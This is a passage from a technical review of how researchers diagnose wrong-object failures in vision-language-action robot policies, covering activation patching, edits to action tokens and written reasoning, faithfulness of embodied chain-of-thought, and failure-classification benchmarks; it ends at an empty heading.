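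Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested smaller changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instruction by using a synonym or a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object, or deleting the text. They then copied activity from the run with the original instruction into the action module, one layer at a time, and measured how far the predicted movement returned towards the demonstrated one.

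Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded strongly to reversed directions and much less to the names of absent objects. The effect was concentrated in the early layers of the action module in GR00T, and spread over the earliest layers and some later ones in π0.5. The results show that the words influence the movement, but not that the policy interprets them correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared each prediction with the original demonstration even when changing "left" to "right" had changed the correct movement.

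Most of the analysis used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a patch from the network's gradients. For GR00T, the estimates closely matched the effects of real patches (r = 0.946). For π0.5, they barely matched (r = 0.089), and for reversed directions they had the wrong sign. The finding that π0.5 responds more to verbs than to nouns relies on these estimates, so it needs confirmation with real patches.

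### When a patch has no effect

A patch can also fail to change anything. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) changed the requested object in 600 simulated scenes and compared OpenVLA's next movement before and after. They counted a response only if the movement changed more than in 95% of cases where they just reworded the request. OpenVLA responded in 6.8% of scenes, barely above the 5% that rewording alone would produce, while another policy, Octo, responded in 42.7%.

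Linear probes could still identify the target from OpenVLA's activity, but preliminary patches had little effect, so Jin and colleagues do not claim to have found the full mechanism. The weak effect is unsurprising given their behavioural result, because copying activity between two runs can change little if the robot moves almost the same way in both. Before patching, an experimenter should check that the robot goes to different objects in the two complete runs.

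### Editing the movement itself

Some policies allow an even later intervention. π0-FAST outputs each movement as a sequence of tokens. The first tokens set the general course, and later ones add detail. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) replaced some of these tokens while a real robot was working and let the policy generate the rest.

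In one test, a blue cube, a green cube, a long blue block and a long green block were placed around a bowl. When asked for the green cube or the long blue block, the robot always picked up the wrong object. Inserting two tokens that encoded a movement towards the correct object raised success from 0% to 100% for both requests. Fewer than a quarter of the tokens in each attempt needed editing.

In a separate test with the vague request "pick up the block", edits to the first two tokens reliably determined which block the robot took. Edits to later tokens had less influence on the choice, though the robot still picked up a block and put it in the bowl.

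The correction shows that the robot could grasp and deliver the requested objects, so it didn't fail for lack of skill. The correction doesn't show why the robot had chosen other objects, because a person supplied the direction, much as a controller did in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' handover tests.

### Which part decides the target

The patching and steering results both indicate that the language-vision part chooses the target and the action module turns that choice into movement. Within the language-vision part, early-layer activity at the instruction tokens selects the object, the image tokens supply its position, and later layers combine the two. Chan and Kao's edits take effect after the target is chosen, so they don't show how the policy chooses it.

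The studies that agree are less independent than their number suggests. The three-site study and the study of connections to the action module both used MolmoAct2, 13 pairs of objects in mirrored layouts, and scenes in which the policy normally followed the request. In a policy with a strong habit, the image might determine the target through the same pathway, despite the activity at the object's name.

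### Patching a failed attempt

These results suggest a way to diagnose a wrong-object failure, although none of the studies tested it. An experimenter would record the network's activity during a failed attempt and a matched successful one, copy activity from the successful attempt into the failed one, one site at a time, and see which change makes the robot reach for the correct object.

Suppose someone asks for the "crimson" mug under a tinted lamp on a familiar table, and the arm reaches for the blue mug. In the matched run, the request is for the "red" mug, the light is white and the table is unfamiliar, but both mugs are in the same places, and the arm reaches the red mug. Any of the three differences could have caused the failure. The accompanying table lists the patches that should restore the correct reach in a model like MolmoAct2, where the image tokens contain no information from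 the request.

| Explanation | Object's name | Image tokens for the mugs | Image tokens for the rest of the table | Readout token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar word misread | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Colours or positions misregistered | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habit triggered by the familiar table | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Word bound to the wrong mug | No | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Movement misses the right target | No | No | No | No |

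Unlike a probe, the test might separate a habit from a binding failure. Replacing the table's image tokens with those from an unfamiliar table should weaken a habit triggered by the table, but a binding failure that mixes up the mugs should persist.

As the last column shows, a successful late patch reveals little about the cause, because it supplies the right destination after the network has made its mistake. It should correct the reach whether the network misread the word, misperceived the mugs or chose the wrong one. If the patch fails, the fault is more likely to be in the action module or the arm. This could be a control error, or the action module could be replaying a motion regardless of the destination it receives.

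Very early patches have the opposite weakness, because copying all the image tokens at the first layer is equivalent to showing the network the other picture. It reveals nothing that changing the lamp and the table wouldn't. Patching only the mugs' tokens is more informative, but the layers mix information between tokens. In MolmoAct2, the 63 tokens covering the objects accounted for 78% of the difference between mirrored layouts at layer 7. The rest had spread to tokens for the unchanged background.

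Even a well-placed patch shows only that the copied activity is sufficient to correct the reach. A strong signal for "red" might overcome a habit that had nothing to do with misreading the word. The experimenter should therefore also copy activity from the failed run into the successful one. If copying the activity at the mug tokens causes the same error there, that activity is a more convincing cause. Copying in random patterns and activity from unrelated tasks would help show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

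Whether the patches work can also depend on how the two runs differ. Many policies use random numbers only in the action module. In those policies, if the same image and request sometimes lead to the red mug and sometimes to the blue one, activity in the language-vision part is identical in both runs, so copying it from one to the other can't change anything. The patches also have to stay in place, with updated recordings, while the arm moves. Otherwise the test covers only the first part of the reach.

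Engineers could check the method on failures with known causes. They could train one policy on demonstrations that nearly always end at the blue mug, run a second under a tinted lamp, and run a third on an arm with a deliberate calibration error. If someone who hadn't been told which fault was which could identify all three from the patches, the method would be worth trying on unplanned failures.

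## What the robot says it is doing

Patching requires full access to the network and a matched successful run. Some policies write a plan, name a target or mark its position before they move. This seems to make failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer could read which mug the robot was heading for.

### How a policy learns to write its reasoning

Roboticists use the term embodied chain-of-thought reasoning for the text a robot writes before it moves. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenVLA to write this text before each movement. The model rephrases the task, then writes a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image and a labelled box around each object, always in that order.

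The original demonstrations contained no such text, so other programs added it afterwards. An object detector supplied the boxes, and a script worked out the direction from the arm's recorded motion. A Gemini model then wrote the plan, the subtask and brief justifications to fit the instruction and the recorded directions. Nobody asked the people steering the arm what they were aiming for, so the policy learned to imitate Gemini's explanations.

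Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, added a second stage of training. After learning from automatically written text, their policy practised in simulation and earned a reward for completing the task, plus a small one for text in the right format. The content of the text earned nothing, so a false description that preceded a success counted for as much as a true one. They write the policy as

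P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) · P(A | V, L, R),

where V is the camera image, L the instruction, R the reasoning text and A the movement. The last factor contains V and L as well as R. The network can therefore compute a movement from the image and the instruction while making little use of what it has just written.

### Reading the two-mug failure

Suppose the red mug is on the left and the blue mug is on the right. Someone asks for the red mug, and the robot lifts the blue one. The text the robot wrote beforehand seems to show what went wrong.

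| Target in the text | Apparent cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug, on the right | Wrong goal or misread request | The text describes a reach that the network had already settled on |
| Red mug, on the right | Perception error | Binding failure, or a habit of writing "right" at this table |
| Red mug, on the left | Control error | The movement did not depend on the text |

The first row fits both a habit of taking the blue mug and a failure to understand "red". In the second row, a list of all the objects would help. If the robot also listed the blue mug as being on the left, it probably swapped the colours. If it listed both mugs in the same place, that would suggest a position error. The third row is the least reliable. If the robot grasped the blue mug smoothly, a control error is unlikely, so something other than the text probably determined the reach.

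Zawalski and colleagues give a real example of the second pattern. Their robot was asked for a screwdriver, but it labelled a hammer as one and reached for it. They attribute the failure to the wrong label, but warn that reading the robot's text is not a "bullet-proof" method, because a policy could write one plan and carry out another.

### When the plan and the movement disagree

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that planned to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. They call this mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the movements the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". With one of their training sets, the policy's written plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most failures arose when it turned a plan into movement.

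To narrow the gap, they had the policy generate ten candidate movement sequences for the same plan, ran each in a copy of the simulator, and used GPT-4o to check the outcomes against the plan. The robot then carried out a sequence that matched. This outperformed other methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. When this worked, the policy could already make the right movement but did not do so reliably from the plan alone.

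But the definition covers more than wrong targets. A robot that plans to lift the soup and drops it also shows a gap between plan and outcome, although it chose the right object. Measuring the gap therefore can't show whether the robot made a control error or didn't follow its plan.

### Replacing the reasoning

An experimenter can test whether the text affects the robot's actions by changing it. Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt their real robot once per attempt with advice, such as where the screwdriver was. ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the advice, and the robot continued from the new text. Success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The advice also gave the robot information it may have lacked, so the experiment tested correction more than whether the robot normally follows its own text.

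Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran a more controlled test with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's Goal tasks, where a policy can't identify the task from the image alone. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts per condition and scored every attempt on the original task.

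| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Original | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the policy from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the policy from the original instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows share the same corrupted instruction and starting positions. Supplying the reasoning from the original instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, with improvement on all ten tasks. The original instruction could affect the robot's movement only through that text, so the text must have influenced what the robot did.

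It did not fully control the robot. Success remained 38.0 points below the uncorrupted level, although the researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The benefit also varied widely by task. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. The conflicting instruction may still have influenced the robot's actions, or the conflict itself may have disrupted them.

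Trinh and colleagues did not test the corrupted instruction without any reasoning, so part of the recovery could have come from removing the wrong text. That part is probably small, because other policies rarely completed these tasks without an instruction, although a corrupted instruction still contains clues such as "turn on".

Success rates also can't show where the arm went when it failed. The researchers watched five attempts in which the instruction named the stove but the altered reasoning named something else. In three attempts, the object named in the altered reasoning was absent from the scene, and the robot turned on the stove. In the other two, the altered reasoning named the cream cheese, which was present, and the robot acted on it. This pattern looks like a change of target, though five attempts at one task are only a hint.

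The reasoning text had an even stronger effect on another policy, GraspVLA. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study that paired GraspVLA's reasoning with mismatched instructions. The policy completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

### Stated grips and moving fingers

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also studied DeepThinkVLA and found much weaker agreement. They used LIBERO-Plus, which alters the textures, lighting and distractors in LIBERO scenes. About 81% of the policy's texts contained an intention to grasp or release. For each of these, they compared the gripper's width before the text with its width during the next ten movements.

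The fingers moved in the stated direction after 9.0% of the intentions and in the opposite direction after 14.9%. After the remaining 76.1%, they moved no more than 2 mm. Results were worst for intentions to release. The gripper closed after 23.7% of them and opened after 8.7%.

These figures partly reflect how movement was measured. If the robot writes "grasp the red mug" while its hand is still 20 cm away, the fingers should stay open. If it already holds the mug, they can't close much further. Both cases count as no movement, though neither contradicts the text. Movements opposite to the text are harder to attribute to the measurement, although a keyword search could misread some of them. For instance, it could take "open the drawer" to mean that the fingers should open, when they need to close on the handle.

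Karnik and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in 100 attempts while leaving the instruction intact.

| Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by the policy | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Object identities changed | 87% |
| Intended actions reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically reliable, and no replacement detectably changed how close the hand came to the target. The gripper's commands did change in 19% to 27% of the altered steps, but gibberish changed them about as often as a meaningful edit did, so the text affected the movement but its meaning did not determine how.

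### How both findings can hold

Trinh and colleagues scored whether the robot completed the right task over a whole attempt, while the finger measurements covered about half a second. A policy could take its target from the text and the timing of its grip from the image, which shows how close the hand is to the object. The text would then help predict which mug the robot was after, but not when it would close its hand.

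This doesn't explain why changing the object names in the text had no clear effect in Karnik and colleagues' test. The instruction in that test still named the correct object, so the policy had another source for its target. By contrast, in Trinh and colleagues' largest recovery, the reasoning was the only input that still named the original goal.

But scores also fell by 20.8 points when they corrupted only the reasoning, so an intact instruction can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. In an earlier round of tests, the same corruption lowered scores by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on LIBERO's Spatial, Long and Object tasks, where the scene or a fixed kind of action already determines more of what the robot should do.

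An even mixture of the four groups would give an average loss of about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues' estimate for changed object identities ranges from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so the task mixture may not account for all of the disagreement either. The two teams edited the text differently, and the altered scenes may also matter. Testing both measures in the same attempts, with the instruction intact and then corrupted, would show how much each difference contributes.

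### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

A policy that performs better after learning to write its reasoning may not follow what it writes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, left the reasoning out of some training examples for a robot-arm policy, so that the policy could act with or without writing out its reasoning. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts either way on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Learning to predict the reasoning text had apparently improved the network's internal representation of the scene, and producing the text during an attempt added little. On a real arm, though, policies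 that wrote out their reasoning still did best.

Yin and colleagues' results also separate the effect of training from the effect of the text. When they changed the simulated arm's joint limits, a policy that had learned reasoning only by imitation lost 32.0 points, about the same as the 31.6 lost by a policy that produced no text. Reinforcement learning reduced the loss to 24.4 points. Hiding the text from this policy raised the loss to 27.7, so the text accounted for less than half of the improvement.

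To study faithfulness in driving, Foutter and colleagues compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. Its predicted path often improved when its reasoning did not. They then trained a policy with an extra reward for consistency between the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path. All the checked links were consistent in 61.4% of new cases, compared with 57.5% for the next best training method and 43.4% for one that rewarded only accurate paths.

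They also painted hazards such as a fallen cyclist into 66 driving scenes. The new policy's reasoning and path were both appropriate responses in 7.6% of them, 1.6 times the rate of the strongest competitor. That is about five scenes compared with three, too few to show that the new policy is better.

As Foutter and colleagues point out, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A robot with a habit of reaching left might write "the red mug is on the left" and then reach left. It would pass every consistency check, even though it would have reached left whatever it wrote. Their stricter standard is that overwriting a step of the reasoning must change the action to match. For a car, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" should produce a right turn.

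At least one driving policy partly meets this standard. Karnik and colleagues steered the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 towards more accurate descriptions while it drove in simulation. Its reasoning then included more intentions to brake, and it slowed down more after them and collided in 10.7% of 300 difficult scenes instead of 15.3%. The same method made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate about what the gripper was holding, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

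### When a stated target counts as evidence

The target named in a robot's text is evidence about a failure if changing it changes the reach to match. To test this, the experimenter should return to the moment just before the wrong reach and change the named target, keeping the image, the request and the arm's pose the same. Unlike edits to internal activity, this test requires only that the experimenter can replace the text before the network computes the movement. The table shows what to replace in the two-mug scene, where the robot reached to the right.

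| Original text | Replacement | Result if the movement follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug, on the right | Red mug, on the left | Reaches left |
| Red mug, on the right | Red mug, on the left | Reaches left |
| Red mug, on the left | Blue mug, on the right | Reach shifts further right |

If the arm makes the same reach after the replacement, the original text doesn't reliably indicate the cause. In the third row, this result would be evidence against a simple control error and would suggest that a habit or another input, rather than the text, had determined the reach.

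The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, cut a policy's reasoning short after step i and measured

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁,

the difference between the resulting movement A_i and the movement A after the full text. With no reasoning at all, the difference was notably small, so the policy already had most of its movement before writing anything. A large difference would show that the text mattered, but gibberish can also disturb a movement. The experimenter should therefore compare the replacement with meaningless text and check that the arm turns towards the newly named mug. Reinserting the robot's own text would show whether the act of insertion alters the reach, a check that Trinh and colleagues made at only one moment.

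The experimenter also has to edit the text the policy used to produce the movement. To save time, some of Duan and colleagues' policies reuse earlier reasoning or update it in the background while the arm moves, so the latest text in the log may be newer than the text that guided the reach.

A successful replacement, like a late patch, explains only the last part of the failure. The robot may have written "blue mug" out of habit or because it misread the request. Rewording the request or moving both mugs to an unfamiliar table could help show which, if the experimenter records how the text changes as well as where the arm goes.

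## Failure reports and why they rarely name the cause

Replacing a robot's text or patching its network requires an experiment on a single failure. Most published accounts of robot failures come from a simpler process, in which a person watches the attempts, or a program reads the simulator's records, and sorts the failures into categories. How much a category reveals about the cause depends largely on the robot's design.

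### Systems with joints to inspect

The cause is easiest to find in a system made of separate parts, such as *FIT-MAC*, where an engineer can compare the logged choice of bowl with the controller's movement.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of comparison. In its robot system, a language model writes a plan and a separate policy carries out each step. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model receives the request, the plan and a picture of the scene, and judges whether the plan is correct. After each step, it compares pictures taken before and after to check whether the step succeeded. If someone asks for the red mug, a plan to lift the blue one should fail the check on the plan. If the plan is correct but the arm lifts the blue mug anyway, only the check on the step should fail.

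On a real arm, the checker was right about 89% of the plans and 77% of the executed steps. The faulty plans were artificial, but the failed steps came from the robot's own attempts. A failed step doesn't fully identify the cause, because the policy may have misread "red", mislocated the mug or missed it.

*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) partly separates perception from control in a vision-language-action model. At key moments, an object detector looks for the objects in the request, and their positions are added to the policy's prompt. If the detector marked the blue mug as the red one, the log would show a perception error outside the policy, whereas if it marked the right mug and the arm went to the other, the fault would be inside the policy. But the policy also receives the camera image and the request, so it can act without using the position in its prompt, much as other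 policies act without using their own written reasoning.

An ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) leaves no such record, so reports of its failures rely on video or, in simulation, on the recorded positions and contacts of objects.

### Where the categories put a wrong object

*Guardian*, *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) and *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) define categories for training AI models to explain robot failures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) and *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) classify the failures of policies tested on the SO-101, an inexpensive tabletop arm. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of a different kind of controller, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which wrote out the arm's movements as numbers. The table compares how each scheme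 would classify a robot that lifts the blue mug instead of the red one.

| Scheme | Category for the wrong object | What decides the category |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, *AHA* | "Wrong target object", one of seven failure modes | The object handled does not match the instruction |
| Ye and colleagues, *RoboFAC* | "Wrong object", a task planning error | The object handled does not match the instruction, but the heading implies faulty planning or failed language grounding |
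| Pacaud and colleagues, *Guardian* | "Wrong object manipulated", under both planning and execution | Whether the mistake is in the plan or in the action |
| Yu and Qiu, SO-101 benchmark | None of its own; the nearest is "state mismatch" | The robot seems to act on a false idea of the scene or the task |
| Tien-Smith and colleagues, *Spa-Bench* | Wrong object, or in some tasks the wrong one of several similar objects | A judgement about which problem was most responsible |
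| Du and colleagues, *AgentRoboCritic* | "Choice", separate from a missed aim | The action contradicts the aim that the controller stated |

The *AHA* category doesn't specify a cause. In its example, a gripper picks up a green cup when the task is to pick up the red one, and any of the faults discussed so far could produce that error. *RoboFAC* classifies a nearly identical event by its cause.

The definitions in *RoboFAC* also overlap. In a wrong-object failure, the robot handles an object b̃ other than the requested object b. In a position deviation, which counts as a motion planning error, the gripper goes to

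p̃ = p + δp,

where p is the correct position and δp is the error. If δp happens to equal the distance and direction from the red mug to the blue one, the gripper arrives at the blue mug. The same video then fits both definitions, and the choice between "language grounding" and "spatial reasoning" depends on which one the annotator considers first.

Yu and Qiu's term "state mismatch" combines even more kinds of failure. They use it for incorrect scene understanding, for errors in grounding the task, and for a robot that carries on after a failed grasp as if it held the object. In this report's terms, the first could be a perception error, the second a binding failure or wrong goal, and the third a replayed sequence.

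### Failures made to order

The three teams that train explanation models know the right label for most of their examples because they created the failures. Ye and colleagues produced 8,960 failures in simulation by replacing part of a correct program with code that introduced an error. They added 480 from a real arm steered by people. To create a wrong-object failure, Duan and colleagues reassigned the gripper positions intended for one object to another.

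Pacaud and colleagues used a simpler method for real robots. They kept recordings of successful attempts and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot correctly lifting a blue mug is labeled a wrong-object failure once the instruction asks for the red mug. The label describes a mismatch between the instruction and the video. Nothing went wrong in the robot, so there is no internal cause to find.

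These examples are useful for teaching a model to notice failures but a poor basis for teaching it causes, because a learned policy can produce the same visible failure for a different reason. Pacaud and colleagues compared their artificial failures with real ones by annotating three failed attempts on each of 92 simulated tasks, and found a similar mix of categories. This supports the claim that the artificial failures are realistic, but it doesn't test whether the causes match, because people labeled the real failures from watching the attempts.

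### What a success rate leaves out

Many studies don't categorise failures at all. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers on learned robot policies often report only a success rate, with little about the number of attempts, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

It can be unclear even whether a robot succeeded. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two considered the attempt a failure and the third considered it a success.

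Recording each step separately can show where a policy fails. In one experiment, two arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it. One policy completed the task in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It then managed to lift the pancake in only 5 attempts, so most of its failures happened at that step. An engineer who had only the 17% success rate might have collected more demonstrations of flipping.

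The step record shows which step failed but not why. The spatula may have slid in at the wrong height because the policy misjudged the pancake's position or because the arm did not follow the command accurately. Since there was only one pancake on the table, the record also could not show whether the policy would choose the wrong object.

### One label for several faults

When a robot misreads a scene and also grips badly, an annotator limited to one category has to decide which fault mattered more. Tien-Smith and colleagues tested three policies on requests that depend on the arrangement of the scene, such as "place the third object from the left in the bowl", and labeled each failure with only the cause that seemed most directly responsible.

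Some patterns were so strong that the judgement can hardly have affected them. On new combinations of familiar objects and descriptions, the robots took the wrong object in 74 of 79 failures on requests about order. When two objects of the same kind differed in state, such as an upright cup and an upside-down one, they took the wrong one in 75 of 77 failures. They didn't act at all in 148 of 150 failures on counting tasks.

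A further test shows more about the cause than the labels do. The researchers repeated 120 of the scenes for each policy with a plainer request. For instance, they asked for the crushed Coke can instead of the crushed can closest to a toy aeroplane.

| Policy | Success with spatial description | Success with direct request |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 (language model frozen) | 41.7% | 81.7% |

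The robots could evidently make most of these movements, so a lack of grasping skill explains few of the additional failures. The comparison doesn't show whether the policy misinterprets "closest" or interprets it correctly but misjudges the distances. Tien-Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to spatial grounding, a term that covers both.

Yu and Qiu also write that each failed attempt received a single main category, but their percentages add up to between 243% and 300% for each policy, so most failures must have received several. For example, when π0.5 failed 18 of 20 attempts at sorting coloured blocks, they recorded unstable grasping in all 18, repeated movements in 17 and a state mismatch in 5. One of π0.5's failures on another task has no category.

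The paper concludes that unstable execution is the main source of failure, but the sorting task gives a reason to doubt this. The robot had to put the pink block on a plate and remove the others, and no policy succeeded in more than 10% of attempts. The failure description for this task combines choosing the wrong object with handling an object badly. If a robot reached for the wrong block and fumbled it, the attempt could therefore be counted as an unstable grasp, without any record of the wrong choice. Execution may still be the main problem on this imprecise arm, but these categories would tend to favour that conclusion.

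### Judging an action by its stated aim

To supply the missing intermediate record, Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a short aim, such as "close the gripper on the red mug", with every movement command. A second copy of the model received the task, the aim and the camera images, and judged whether the action had achieved the aim. If it had not, the judge chose among seven categories, including failed grasps, misalignment, collisions and wrong choices.

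When given the stated aim of each action, the judge chose the same category as the human annotators for 80.68% of 264 failed actions. Without the aim, it did so for 25.00%, because it classed most actions as impossible to judge. The same motion could be an incomplete reach, a missed alignment or a failed grasp, depending on the intended result. Images and an overall task are therefore often not enough to identify the visible fault in a single action, let alone its cause.

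This method has a serious gap in detecting wrong goals, because the category "choice" applies only when the robot contradicts its own aim. If the task requires key 3, a robot that aims for key 3 but presses key 7 has made a wrong choice, but if it states that it will press key 7 and does so, the action counts as a success. Likewise, a robot asked to lift the red mug would receive no failure label if it wrote "lift the blue mug" and then lifted the blue one.

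Wrong choices made up only 0.2% of failed actions over 12 benchmarks, and Du and colleagues take this as evidence of reliable semantic grounding. It is good evidence that the arm went to the object the model had named, but it doesn't show that the model had named the right object. Among attempts where the judge found no action that missed its aim, 75.1% succeeded at the task and the rest failed. Wrong aims, missing steps, time limits and actions the judge couldn't verify could each explain some of these failures. Comparing each stated aim with the original task would show how many involved the wrong target.

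### Reports that stop at behaviour

*PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) labels a failed attempt by the first required step that is missing. A program checks the simulator's exact record for whether the gripper was near the relevant object, touched it, held it and brought it to its destination. The paper calls this attribution "behavioral rather than causal" and leaves a failure unclassified if the rules don't fit.

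They tested three policies on the same 380 simulated LIBERO attempts.

| First missing step | π0.5 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Contact | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Grasp | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| Stable hold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Placing or inserting | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| All failures | 10 | 35 | 110 |

The share of failures left unclassified ranges from 14.5% for OpenVLA to 25.7% for UniVLA. Forcing every failure into a category would make the results look more complete but hide this uncertainty.

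Because the attempts had matching starting positions, Ly and Le could also calculate which steps accounted for the difference between two policies. Let W be the number of attempts that only the better policy completed, and L the number that only the weaker one completed. With W_k and L_k as the attempts in which the losing policy first failed at step k, the share of the difference due to that step is

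R_k = (W_k − L_k) / (W − L).

UniVLA completed 97 attempts that OpenVLA failed, and OpenVLA completed 22 that UniVLA failed, a net difference of 75. Approach, contact and grasp together accounted for 60% of that difference, so these steps, which come before the robot lifts the object, are a good place for an engineer to start improving OpenVLA.

The engineer would not yet know whether to fix the robot's aim or its choice of object. The program checks only whether the gripper came near the relevant object, so a reach for a distractor has no label of its own. It would usually count as a missing approach, or as a missing contact if the two objects were close together. OpenVLA's 19 missing approaches could include reaches for another object, reaches to a wrongly estimated position and arms that stalled. The simulator has every object's position, so a small addition to the program could record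 what the gripper touched.

In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated arm in 800 attempts at tasks that require memory, and it succeeded in 737. They were similarly careful in classifying the 63 failures. They sorted them by observable behaviour and did not label any of them a memory failure, although the benchmark was designed to test memory.

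Jedlicki and colleagues' caution matters most in a task where a cube slides back and forth across a target and the robot must press a button to stop it there, for instance on its second arrival. In 12 of the 23 failures, the gripper touched the button while the model was only positioning the gripper. In the other 11, the robot pressed too late. The researchers state that errors in counting or perception remain possible. The model's last message always specified the arrival it was waiting for, which might suggest that it had counted correctly and mistimed the press, but they did not check these messages against the cube's movements.

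Another group of failures shows how a success rule can affect a diagnosis. In 23 attempts at a cube-moving task, all of which required a push, the model described the push correctly but declared the task complete too early. It had left the gripper closed, and the benchmark required an open gripper at the end. Someone who knew only that the robot had failed to reproduce a demonstrated movement might blame its memory, but the missed condition has little to do with remembering the push.

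### When an improvement serves as the diagnosis

Papers that introduce a new training method often attribute the old method's failures to the problem the new one addresses. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that VLAs learn to ignore language because their training data contain far more variety in images and movements than in instructions. They first trained the part that generates movements on images alone, then added the instructions. They compared the resulting model with π0.5 on a real arm, using requests to put an object in a container.

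| Condition | π0.5 | *APT* |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| New objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| New objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Xu and colleagues treat all the conditions with new objects as tests of language generalisation. But a new object brings a new appearance as well as a new word, and often a shape that needs a different grip. The success counts can't show which of these caused π0.5's failures. The researchers report that π0.5 sometimes failed to pick up the new object and sometimes grasped another one.

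In a harder version, other objects surrounded the target. The paper reports that π0.5 frequently chose the wrong object when colours were similar, for example taking a grape for an eggplant, and calls this a grounding error. A perception error would fit the similarity in colour just as well. The policy may have been unable to tell the two purple objects apart, or it may have ignored the word "eggplant" and gone to a familiar object. Replacing the grape with a familiar object of another colour would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy that simply prefers familiar objects should still take the replacement. "Frequently" is also based on a small sample, since π0.5 made only 20 cluttered attempts with new objects and failed 13.

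In one set of simulated tasks with exchanged object positions, *APT* scored below π0.5. The paper attributes this to control, explaining that the model mostly followed the instruction but may have failed to avoid obstacles. A count of how often the gripper headed for the right object before a collision would support this explanation.

A test with combined requests is better evidence of a language problem. π0.5 and *APT* did about equally well when the researchers gave two tasks one after the other, but π0.5 nearly always failed when a single request contained both. It typically tried to put every requested object into the first task's storage box. The objects were familiar, and π0.5 could do each task separately more than 80% of the time, so poor perception or grasping is an unlikely cause. The policy may have failed to parse the longer request, as Xu and colleagues believe, or it may have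 had a habit of filling that box. If it filled the same box even when the request named the other task first, a habit would be the better explanation.

Yang and colleagues infer a perception problem from the higher success rate of their system, which uses an object detector. They compared it with a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. With familiar objects, the ordinary policy succeeded in 90.4% of attempts and their system in 97.4%. With new objects the rates were 54.8% and 85.1%, and in scenes with added look-alike distractors they were 47.6% and 80.3%. They attribute the improvement to the detector identifying the target, so that the policy no longer confuses it with similar objects.

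When look-alikes were added in the last condition, the ordinary policy's success rate fell by 7.2 percentage points and the new system's by 4.8. Most of the new system's advantage therefore existed before the look-alikes were added, so confusion between similar objects is a doubtful explanation for most of the ordinary policy's failures. The detector could have helped in other ways. For example, giving a policy the red mug's position might overcome a habit of reaching for the blue one, even if the policy had perceived both colours correctly. The new system was also trained with rewards for success, and its prompt included the gripper's position and depth estimates. The researchers could isolate the effect of the target's position by keeping the trained policy and replacing that position in its prompt with a distractor's.

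### Agreement between annotators

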